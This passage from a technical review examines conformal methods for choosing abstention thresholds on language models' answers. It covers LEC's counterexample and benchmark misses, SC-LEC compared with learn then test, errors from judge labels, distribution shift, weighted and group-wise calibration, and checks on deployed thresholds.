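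Wang and colleagues calculated the result exactly by summing over all 3,276 ways to divide 25 answers among the four bands. LEC releases answers in 46% of calibration sets. Its expected retention is 26.0%, and its marginal selective error rate is 20.8%. LEC's formula can also be read as placing the threshold at the next calibration score up, which gives a marginal selective error rate of 25.0%.

The miss is only 0.8 points, and Wang and colleagues examined 33 combinations of distribution and sample size before choosing this one. The example therefore disproves the theorem but does not show that misses are common. On another invented distribution, with five bands and 50 calibration answers, LEC's expected linear loss was slightly negative, so LEC met the target on average.

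### LEC's misses on benchmarks

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested LEC on three question-answering benchmarks with four models and five targets from 5% to 30%, for 60 settings in total. For each setting, they split the questions at random 100 times and divided the total number of released errors by the total number of released answers across all splits. This pooled error rate exceeded the target in 21 settings: 13 on TriviaQA, six on CommonsenseQA and two on ARC-Challenge.

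LEC landed slightly above its target in 21 of the 60 settings, which is close to what chance would produce for a rule that hits its target exactly on average. In 24 settings, the model's overall error rate was low enough that LEC released more than 99% of the answers and still met the target. This leaves 36 settings in which the target could limit how many answers LEC released, and such a rule would land slightly above the target in about 18 of them.

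The intervals are more informative. The theorem should apply to random splits of a fixed set of questions, since those are exchangeable. With enough splits, the pooled rate would then have to be at or below the target. Wang and colleagues resampled the 100 splits to get an interval for each setting, and in four settings, all on TriviaQA, the whole interval was above the target. If these are 95% intervals, one or two would be entirely above the target by chance even if LEC's true rate equaled the target in every setting. I read this as modest evidence of real misses on TriviaQA and little evidence of them elsewhere. It isn't direct evidence about questions from outside the benchmarks.

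The largest misses came with very low retention, as this table of TriviaQA results shows. The last column is retention times the difference between the error rate and the target.

| Model and target | Retention | Pooled error rate | Mean linear loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 5% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 0.0006 |
| Qwen3-8B, 5% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 0.0007 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 5% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 0.0011 |
| Qwen3-32B, 5% | 14.5% | 5.2% | 0.0003 |
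| Qwen3-32B, 10% | 26.4% | 10.3% | 0.0008 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same linear loss, but the error rate exceeds the target by 2.3 points in one and 0.3 points in the other. Across all 60 settings, the mean linear loss never exceeded about 0.0015. A loss of that size adds 0.3 points to the selective error rate at 50% retention and 5 points at 3% retention. LEC is therefore a reasonable approximation when it releases a large share of the answers, but a risky one when it releases a few percent.

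The original LEC experiments would tend to hide this problem. They averaged the error fraction over 500 splits, counting a split as zero if it released no answers. That average is closer to the false discovery rate than to the marginal rate in the theorem, and the two rates differ most when many splits release few or no answers.

### A margin for the search

Aldirawi and colleagues keep the standard conformal rule and calculate how far its expected loss can exceed the target when the loss is not monotone. Their extreme case has independent unsafe candidates and one safe fallback. The expected loss is then p, the unsafe candidates' true loss, multiplied by the chance that at least one of them passes by luck.

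With 100 unsafe candidates, 1,000 calibration questions and a 10% target, the expected loss peaks at about 11.5%, when p is a little above 11.5%. A smaller p adds less loss when a candidate passes, and a candidate with a much larger p rarely passes. More calibration data always helps, because each candidate's chance of passing by luck falls exponentially with the number of calibration questions, n. To keep the risk under control, n only has to grow in proportion to log m.

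For independent draws, a fixed list of m candidates and any loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at most α plus

D = √( ln(2m) / (2n) ) + 1 / ( 2√( 2n ln(2m) ) )

This assumes that the fallback candidate has a true loss of at most α. With 100 candidates and 1,000 questions, D is 0.056, so a 10% target guarantees only that the loss is at most 15.6%. Lowering the target by D before calibrating removes the excess.

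That correction is nearly as large as the margin for a high-probability guarantee. At δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction over the same 100 candidates needs a margin of √(ln(100/0.05)/2,000), or 0.062, so giving up the high-probability guarantee would save less than a tenth of the margin. The saving is small because the proof bounds the largest gap between observed and true loss over all the candidates, and the Hoeffding–Bonferroni margin has to cover that same gap.

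For this selection rule, an excess of order √(log m / n) is unavoidable in general, but a different rule could do better.

For selective error, the correction makes it much harder for a threshold to pass. The linear loss must be raised by α to lie between 0 and 1, and a threshold then passes only if its observed mean linear loss is below about −D. With nine candidates and 1,000 questions, D is 0.045. The lowest mean in the nine-threshold example is −0.026, so no threshold passes. If the observed rates stayed the same, the first threshold would pass at about 3,100 questions, and it would keep 386 of every 800 correct answers. The exact test in a fixed sequence keeps 600 of every 800 with only 1,000 questions and gives a stronger guarantee.

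Once the target is lowered, the theorem also requires a fallback whose true loss is at most α − D. Abstaining on every question has a linear loss of exactly 0, or α after the shift, so it does not qualify. The deployer instead needs a threshold already known to be safe by a margin of D.

### How far one question moves the threshold

Angelopoulos observes that a search is risky only if its result depends heavily on individual calibration questions. To measure this dependence, one chooses a reference threshold from all n + 1 questions, then chooses again with each question left out in turn. The rule is β-stable if, on average, the left-out questions have a loss at most β higher at the thresholds chosen without them than at the reference threshold. If the reference threshold has an expected loss of at most α − β, the deployed threshold has an expected loss of at most α. Conformal risk control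 with a monotone loss is the special case β = 0.

For selective classification, let K be the largest number of ranks that the threshold moves when one question is left out. Angelopoulos proves that the rule is stable with

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × 𝔼[K] / (n + 1)

The twelve-answer example from the start shows how large K can get. At a 10% target, the loosest threshold with an error rate of at most 10% releases ten answers, and its running loss is exactly 0. Leaving out one of those correct answers raises the loss to 0.1. Every threshold back to rank 2 then fails too, so the selected threshold moves by eight ranks. With K = 8, β would be 1.2, which is useless for a loss that varies by at most 1.

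Angelopoulos argues that K is small if the score ranks answers reasonably well, and bounds K's average by the expected number of ranks at which the running error rate falls in a thin band just above α. That bound can't hold in general. With answers ranked from most to least confident, at most two of the twelve ranks fall in the band, yet the threshold moves by eight ranks. The proof counts only the ranks that can switch between passing and failing, but the threshold can also jump across ranks that fail either way. It is still plausible that K is small when the ranking is good, because the threshold can't jump far if the running error rate crosses α only once.

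The paper then concludes that the selective error rate is at most α + β. This step leaves out a division by retention. The stability theorem limits only the mean linear loss to β, so the correct bound, as Wang and colleagues point out, is

selective error rate ≤ α + β / expected retention

The omission matters, for example, when a model is wrong 99% of the time and its confidence scores are random noise. With a 10% target and 99 calibration questions, the rule nearly always abstains. In about one in a hundred calibration sets, the most confident answer happens to be correct, and the rule then releases the few new answers that score at least as high. K averages about 0.03, so β is about 0.0005. The published bound on the selective error rate is therefore 10.1%, but the true rate is 99%. Expected retention is about 0.0002, so dividing β by it gives a bound above 100%, which is valid but uninformative.

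In practice, Angelopoulos estimates β with the bootstrap, drawing many data sets from the calibration questions, with repeats, and measuring the change in loss on each. For an image classifier on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy among released predictions, the estimate was 0.006. Without a correction, accuracy was just below 90%. Lowering the target error rate by 0.006 raised it to just above 90%. Learn then test at δ = 10% was much more conservative.

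An estimate of 0.006 is small if the system releases most of its predictions. It corresponds to 1 percentage point of selective error at 60% retention, but 6 points at 10% retention. The paper leaves a proof for the bootstrap estimate to future work. Bootstrap samples contain repeated questions, so a question may be left out while a copy of it stays in, which could make the rule look more stable than it is.

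Stability is much easier to achieve with smoother losses. In a task that marks polyps in medical images, where the loss is the share of wrongly marked pixels, the estimate was only 0.00007. Each image's loss in that task changes gradually with the threshold, whereas in selective classification an answer's loss jumps when the threshold passes the answer's score.

### Starting from a threshold known to be safe

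Wang and colleagues build on this in SC-LEC, which aims for α itself with no slack to divide. They write the expected linear loss as

expected linear loss = stability gap − reserve

The reserve is how far below 0 the average loss would be if the rule could use all n + 1 questions. The stability gap is the average increase in a question's loss when the rule chooses a threshold without that question. The target holds if the reserve is at least as large as the gap. In the four-band counterexample, LEC's gap of 0.0248 exceeds its reserve of 0.0227.

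The gap is hard to bound when the threshold can take any value. On the five-band distribution where LEC met its target, the actual gap was about 0.025, but the paper's best general bound was 0.089. SC-LEC therefore limits how far the threshold search can go.

1. One set of questions supplies 20 candidate thresholds, using only their scores.
2. A second, labelled set gives an upper bound on the mean linear loss at each candidate, and the bounds hold together with probability 1 − δ. The candidate with the lowest bound becomes the *anchor*. Its certified margin, η, is the distance of that bound below 0.
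3. The margin determines a number h. The search may extend at most h calibration answers beyond the anchor.
4. A third, labelled set picks the loosest threshold in that window whose running total passes. If none passes, the system abstains.

There are two ways to calculate h. The simpler one, SC-D, adds up the best and worst that can happen. Releasing everything up to the anchor contributes at most −η to the expected loss. By exchangeability, a new question falls between the anchor and the end of the window with probability at most h/(n + 1), and its loss there is at most 1 − α. Apart from a small allowance for abstaining by bad luck, the expected loss is therefore at most 0 if

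h ≤ (n + 1) × η / (1 − α)

The other certificate, SC-S, uses the stability gap. It requires the running total at the deployed threshold to be at or below −c, where the buffer c must cover up to h answers that could switch between released and withheld. For Qwen2.5-32B on CommonsenseQA, one split at a 20% target had a certified margin of 0.081 and 2,738 final calibration questions. SC-D allowed a window of 275 answers on this split, while SC-S allowed 190 and required a buffer of 154. With the same anchor and a target of at most one third, SC-D always releases at least as many answers as SC-S.

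Both calculations assume that every extra answer could be wrong. In that setting, SC-D raised average retention from 67.3% at the anchor to 77.5%, and only 23.4% of the added answers were wrong. With a 20% target, each added answer used up about 0.034 of margin on average (0.234 − 0.2), while the certificate reserved 0.8 (1 − 0.2). The model was wrong on 16% of all questions, so releasing every answer would still have met the target.

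SC-D's proof also doesn't use the labels inside the window. If the system always placed its threshold at the end of the window, the same bound would hold even with no labels in the third set. The system uses these labels only to pick a stricter threshold when the running total looks bad, so most of them would probably be better used to certify the anchor. For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, changing the ratio of final calibration labels to certification labels from 3:1 to 1:3 raised SC-D's retention from 33.7% to 39.7%.

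The window adds little when the margin is small, as in the nine-threshold example. If the deployer knew that the true margin at the 400 threshold was 0.026, SC-D with 1,000 calibration questions could extend the release from 400 answers to 428. If the deployer has to certify that margin from another 1,000 labels, the certified margin is only about 0.004 even with a single candidate, and the window is empty.

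Low retention makes certification difficult because the margin equals retention times the gap between the target and the error rate. An anchor that releases 10% of the answers with no errors has a margin of only 0.02 at a 20% target. SC-LEC also tests the linear loss over all questions with a Chernoff-type bound. At 20% retention, a 5% error rate and a 10% target, that bound needs about 5,200 questions to certify one threshold at δ = 5%, compared with 600 for the exact test on released answers. On TriviaQA at a 20% target, Qwen2.5-7B had a certified anchor in only 2 of 100 splits and Qwen3-8B in 28. SC-S was unavailable for all four models.

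### SC-LEC against learn then test

Wang and colleagues compared SC-D with the same learn-then-test baseline they had compared with LEC. Learn then test had higher retention in 51 of the 60 settings, equal retention in three and lower retention in six. In the three ties, neither method released any answers. The six settings where learn then test had lower retention were all on ARC-Challenge. Both methods released more than 99.5% of the answers there, and the difference of about a quarter of a percentage point could be due to learn then test's coarse grid of candidate thresholds.

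The table gives retention in five of the settings. The last two columns show results for learn then test, first with only the final calibration labels and then with the certification labels added.

| Setting | LEC | Anchor | SC-D | Learn then test | Learn then test, pooled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B, 10% | 73.6% | 47.4% | 49.3% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B, 20% | 100.0% | 67.3% | 77.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
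| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B, 10% | 99.5% | 74.1% | 77.6% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B, 10% | 38.7% | 0% | 0% | 19.1% | 29.2% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B, 20% | 39.2% | 23.2% | 23.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% |

The counts of 51, three and six are the same for both versions of learn then test. SC-D used as many labels as the pooled version.

Part of SC-D's deficit comes from how it chooses the anchor. In the main experiments, it uses the candidate with the largest margin, which is often strict. Wang and colleagues also tried the loosest candidate that passes. At a 20% target, this raised SC-D's retention on CommonsenseQA from 67.2% to 93.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 60.7% to 85.7% for Qwen3-8B. Learn then test reached 93.0% and 85.9% with fewer than half as many labels as SC-D, and 94.9% and 88.2% with the same number. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, SC-D stayed at 0.4% with the looser anchor, while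 learn then test released 25.6%.

The guarantees don't make up for the lower retention. Learn then test guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that the threshold in use meets the target. SC-LEC guarantees, with probability 1 − δ over the selection and certification data, only that the target is met on average over possible final calibration sets. A deployer has one such set and could still get a bad threshold. Averaged over the certification data too, SC-LEC's marginal selective error rate can exceed α by the same slack that any high-probability guarantee leaves, so its proof limits the average no more tightly than learn then test does.

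Wang and colleagues say that learn then test may be preferable for a fixed deployment, and that their method showed no practical advantage over it in experiments where both gave the same guarantee. Their learn then test baseline could also be stronger, because testing in a fixed sequence would avoid the Bonferroni correction.

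## Checking that a calibrated threshold holds in use

The proof behind a calibrated threshold applies only if the code matches the formula, the labels are correct, and users keep asking questions like those used for calibration. Any of these conditions can fail in practice. For COIN and A-CRC-QA, for example, the code probably differs from the formula. Each condition needs its own check, because a test that catches one failure can miss the others.

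### What random splits can show

Most papers on abstention thresholds test them on a single labelled benchmark. The researchers split it at random, set the threshold on one part, measure the error rate on the other, and average over many repeats. For LEC, Wang and colleagues used 500 splits. The average estimates the marginal error rate, so, as with COIN and CIC, it doesn't show how often an individual threshold misses the target.

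In an object-detection experiment by Aldirawi and colleagues with a target loss of 33%, standard conformal risk control had an average loss close to 33% over 3,000 splits, but about 48% of the splits exceeded the target.

Counting the splits whose test error exceeds the target is more informative, but noise in the test set inflates the count. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) split 1,172 science questions into halves and applied a Clopper–Pearson rule with a 10% error target and δ = 5%. For Qwen3-4B, the test error exceeded 10% in 11% of 500 splits. They attribute the excess over 5% to the small calibration set.

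A valid rule would give a similar figure. At δ = 5%, the exact test leaves the observed error rate about 1.645 standard errors below the target, so the true rate exceeds the target in about 5% of calibration sets. A test set of the same size adds an equal amount of noise, so the gap between the test and calibration rates has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, and the test rate exceeds the target about 12% of the time. With a test set four times as large, this would fall to about 7%. The rule used by Salem and colleagues also searches 100 thresholds without a correction, which may have caused some real failures, but the experiment can't separate these from test noise.

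Splitting a benchmark more times doesn't add questions, so it doesn't make the benchmark a more precise guide to the wider population. If 10% of 1,000 released answers are wrong, that rate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points as an estimate for the population, regardless of the number of splits. In their paper on stability-compensated calibration, Wang and colleagues warn that summaries of results across splits don't measure how often a guarantee fails in the population. Their warning also applies to their own finding that LEC exceeded its target in 21 of 60 settings.

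### Simulating calibration sets

A simulation can measure the failure rate directly, because the true error rate at every threshold is known.

1. Choose a distribution, for example scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a fixed error probability in each band of scores.
2. Draw a calibration set of the planned size and run the complete deployment code on it, including the search.
3. Calculate the true error rate and retention of the chosen threshold from the distribution.
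4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and keep every result, including the draws where the rule abstained.

The share of draws with a true error rate above α estimates the failure probability without test-set noise. If that probability is 5%, the estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

One of the distributions should match the error rates in the deployer's labelled data. Others should be difficult, such as one where the score is pure noise and the error rate is just above the target, or one where a cluster of errors falls among the most confident answers. A rule that skips a necessary correction is most likely to fail on these.

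Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on the first stage of SC-LEC, which computes upper bounds for 20 candidate thresholds. With 3,000 labels and an allowed failure rate (δ) of 5%, all 20 bounds held in each of 1,000 draws. The true failure rate is therefore probably below 0.3%, so the bounds are much looser than δ requires.

A failure rate means little without the retention rate, because a rule that never answers never fails. When Wang and colleagues raised the error rate among the most confident answers to 19%, just under the 20% target, the method certified no threshold in any draw. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call their own record of no violations at a 5% target vacuous, because the system had abstained on nearly everything.

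Abstaining draws should count toward the overall failure rate, but the failure rate among the other draws also matters. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 draws release nothing, and 40 of the remaining 100 give an unsafe threshold. The overall failure rate is 4%, which satisfies a guarantee with δ = 5%. But 40% of the thresholds obtained are unsafe, and this is the rate that applies to a deployer who has obtained one.

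The spread of the true error rates also matters. Two rules can both miss a 10% target in 5% of draws, with error rates in those draws of around 11% for one rule and 40% for the other. Reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of the true error rate, along with the retention in those draws, would show this difference.

### When the labels are wrong

A simulation tests the rule and the code but assumes the labels are correct. If the labels come from a similarity score or a model judge, the guarantee applies to those labels rather than to whether the answers are actually right.

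Suppose a system releases 1,000 answers and the judge marks 100 of them wrong. If 3% of the 900 answers it marks correct are in fact wrong, that adds 27 errors. The true error rate is 12.7% if all 100 judged errors are real. In general,

true error rate = j(1 − f) + (1 − j)g

where j is the judged error rate, f is the share of judged errors that are really correct answers, and g is the share of answers judged correct that are really wrong.

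If every answer judged wrong really is wrong (f = 0), but 3% of the answers judged correct are also wrong (g = 3%), then keeping the true error rate at or below 10% requires a judged error rate of at most (0.10 − 0.03)/0.97, or 7.2%. If g is above 10%, even a judged error rate of zero is not enough.

The deployer has to estimate g from human labels and allow for sampling error in that estimate. Suppose the threshold was fixed in advance, and people check 500 released answers that the judge marked correct and find 15 wrong. The exact upper bound on g at 97.5% confidence is 4.9%. The two bounds together certify an error rate of at most 10% at δ = 5% only if the upper bound on the judged error rate, also at 97.5% confidence, is at most 5.4%. The sample should include only released answers, because the judge may do worse on those than on answers in general. For example, if the judge and the model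 share a misconception, the model will be confident in its wrong answer and the judge will mark it correct.

Exact matching against a list of reference answers tends to err in the other direction. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses from their experiments. All 64 that exact matching had marked correct were correct, but so were 40 of the 62 it had marked wrong. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so these counts don't give an overall rate. But if a third of the answers marked wrong were correct, a measured error rate of 10% would mean a true rate of 6.7%, and the system would be rejecting correct answers unnecessarily.

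*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* uses human labels to decide when the judge should abstain. Its limit on the error rate covers all the judge's verdicts together. If 4% of all verdicts are wrong and the system releases half of the judged answers, up to 8% of the verdicts on released answers could be wrong. The answers on which the judge abstains are probably harder than average, so dropping them from the calibration set would make the model look more accurate than it is. Instead, the deployer can have people label those answers or count them as errors.

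### When the questions change

Terven and colleagues fitted a confidence filter on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to NQ-Open, which consists of questions that people had typed into Google. The filter released an answer if its estimated chance of being correct was above 65%. The error rate among released answers rose from 23.0% to 63.2%, even though the share of answers released fell from 40.2% to 21.2%. With a separately trained selector, the error rate rose from 16.2% to 45.7%. These figures rely on exact matching, which can mark correct answers as wrong, so the true error rates are probably lower. The filter had no finite-sample guarantee, even on TriviaQA.

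Saeed and colleagues tested thresholds that had a guarantee, using models that choose one option from a list, such as the topic of a news article. They certified the thresholds by learn then test, with a 10% error target and δ = 10%, then applied them to nine changed sets of questions, with three training runs for each. When the score was the top option's probability, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests, and its error rate averaged 16.0%. When the score was a learned one that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, the model exceeded the target in 5 tests, and its error rate averaged 6.4%. They suggest that a threshold on the top option's probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.

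On two of the sets, even the model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have accepted many answers while keeping errors within the target. In another test, Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every possible answer was wrong, but their system still answered about 60% of those questions.

Some changes do less damage. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one benchmark of long factual answers kept errors, averaged over several models, broadly near their targets on a second benchmark. The error rate also held steady in Ortiz's test with fewer video frames, even though the model's median stated confidence stayed at 0.9.

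### Changed mixtures and weighted calibration

Sometimes the kinds of questions stay the same and only their proportions change. In a hypothetical example, 80% of a system's questions are general and 20% are specialist, and the system answers the same share of each.

| Group | Answers released | Errors | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Specialist | 200 | 60 | 30% |
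| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The overall error rate meets a 10% target, but specialist users see an error rate of 30%. If specialist questions grow to half of the total, the overall rate rises to 17.5%, even though the model still errs on 30% of specialist questions and 5% of the others.

Weighted calibration corrects for the new mixture. Each calibration question gets a weight equal to how common its type is in deployment divided by how common it was in calibration. Here the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a general question and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a specialist one. The weighted error rate is

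(40 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5) / (800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5) = 17.5%

so the rule would now reject this threshold. For methods based on the linear loss, the weight multiplies each question's loss.

Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few specialist answers now have large weights. The standard error rises from about 0.9 points to 1.7. In the bound that Aldirawi and colleagues prove for weighted calibration, the main correction is proportional to the largest weight. With 100 candidates and 1,000 questions, a largest weight of 2.5 raises the correction from 5.6 to 14 points, which is more than the 10% target. Reducing it to 5.6 points again would take 6.25 times as many questions.

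Aldirawi and colleagues' proof also assumes that the weights are known. In practice a deployer has to estimate them, which can shift the estimated loss at any fixed threshold by as much as the average error in the weights. They leave a finite-sample guarantee with estimated weights to future work.

Weights based on question type work only if the error rate within each type stays the same. If the new specialist questions are harder than the old ones, the weighted estimate of the error rate will be too low. Weighting also can't help with a type of question that never appeared in the calibration set, because the set has no examples of it to weight.

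### Separate thresholds for groups

Weighting the calibration set controls the overall error rate for a new mixture, but specialist users could still see far more errors than everyone else. One remedy is to withhold all specialist answers, which loses 140 correct answers in the example. Another is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group.

Salem and colleagues tested separate thresholds on science questions grouped by difficulty. When the mix of groups changed moderately, a single overall threshold exceeded its 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. They had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score, so the result partly follows from that definition, but the problem persisted when they used another model's score.

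Salem and colleagues tested their method of calibrating by group with no change in the mixture. The selective error rate never exceeded the 10% limit in 500 trials for Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B, and exceeded it in 3% of trials for the less accurate Gemma-3-4B. But retention for Qwen3-4B fell from 84.9% with the single threshold to 47.8%, and its selective error rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the limit. Salem and colleagues attribute 10.6 of the 37.1 percentage points of lost retention to the Bonferroni correction across groups and most of the rest to how they calibrate each level of the grouping.

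Each group also needs enough labels. With five groups and a total δ of 5%, each group is tested at 1%. To pass at a 10% error target, a group needs at least 44 released answers with no errors, compared with 29 for a single test at 5%.

### Signs of trouble and what to do

Once the system is running, people should regularly label a random sample of released answers. Suppose they treat 28 or more errors in a sample of 200 as a sign that the error rate has risen. They will see that many about 4% of the time if the true rate is still 10%, and about two-thirds of the time if it has risen to 15%, so a single sample of this size will often miss a serious change. Monthly checks need a statistical test that allows repeated looks at the data.

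To tell whether the threshold is too strict, people also need to label some of the answers the system withheld just above it, because a sample of released answers can't show this.

Some warning signs can be detected without labels. A sudden change in retention means that the scores have changed. In windows of 50 questions, Saeed and colleagues also compared how often the model chose each option with how often it usually did. This detected 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct options, which confidence-based detectors had missed. But accuracy hadn't fallen in those cases, so such an alarm is a reason to collect labels before changing the threshold.

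| Sign | Likely problem | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than δ of simulated draws fail | Too strict: the bound is loose or the correction is heavier than necessary | Use the exact test in a fixed sequence |
| The rule releases nothing, although the most confident answers are well under the target | Too strict for the number of labels | Label more confident answers |
| The rule releases nothing, and even the most confident answers exceed the target | Probably no safe threshold exists | Improve the score or the model |
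| The average error meets the target, but about half of simulated draws exceed it | Too loose for a single long deployment | Switch to a high-probability rule |
| Clearly more than δ of simulated draws fail | Invalid rule or faulty code | Fix the search, then simulate again |
| Simulations pass, but a fresh human-labelled sample fails | Wrong calibration labels or changed questions | Recheck some of the old labels; if they are right, recalibrate on recent questions |
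| The overall sample passes, but one group fails | The average hides that group's errors | Withhold that group's answers or calibrate it separately |

Recalibration takes time, and tightening the threshold in the meantime may not be enough. When Terven and colleagues raised the confidence cut-off from 65% to 85% on NQ-Open, the selector answered only 4.3% of the questions, and 33.8% of those answers were still wrong. Until new labels are available, only withholding every answer of the affected kind is certain to meet the target.
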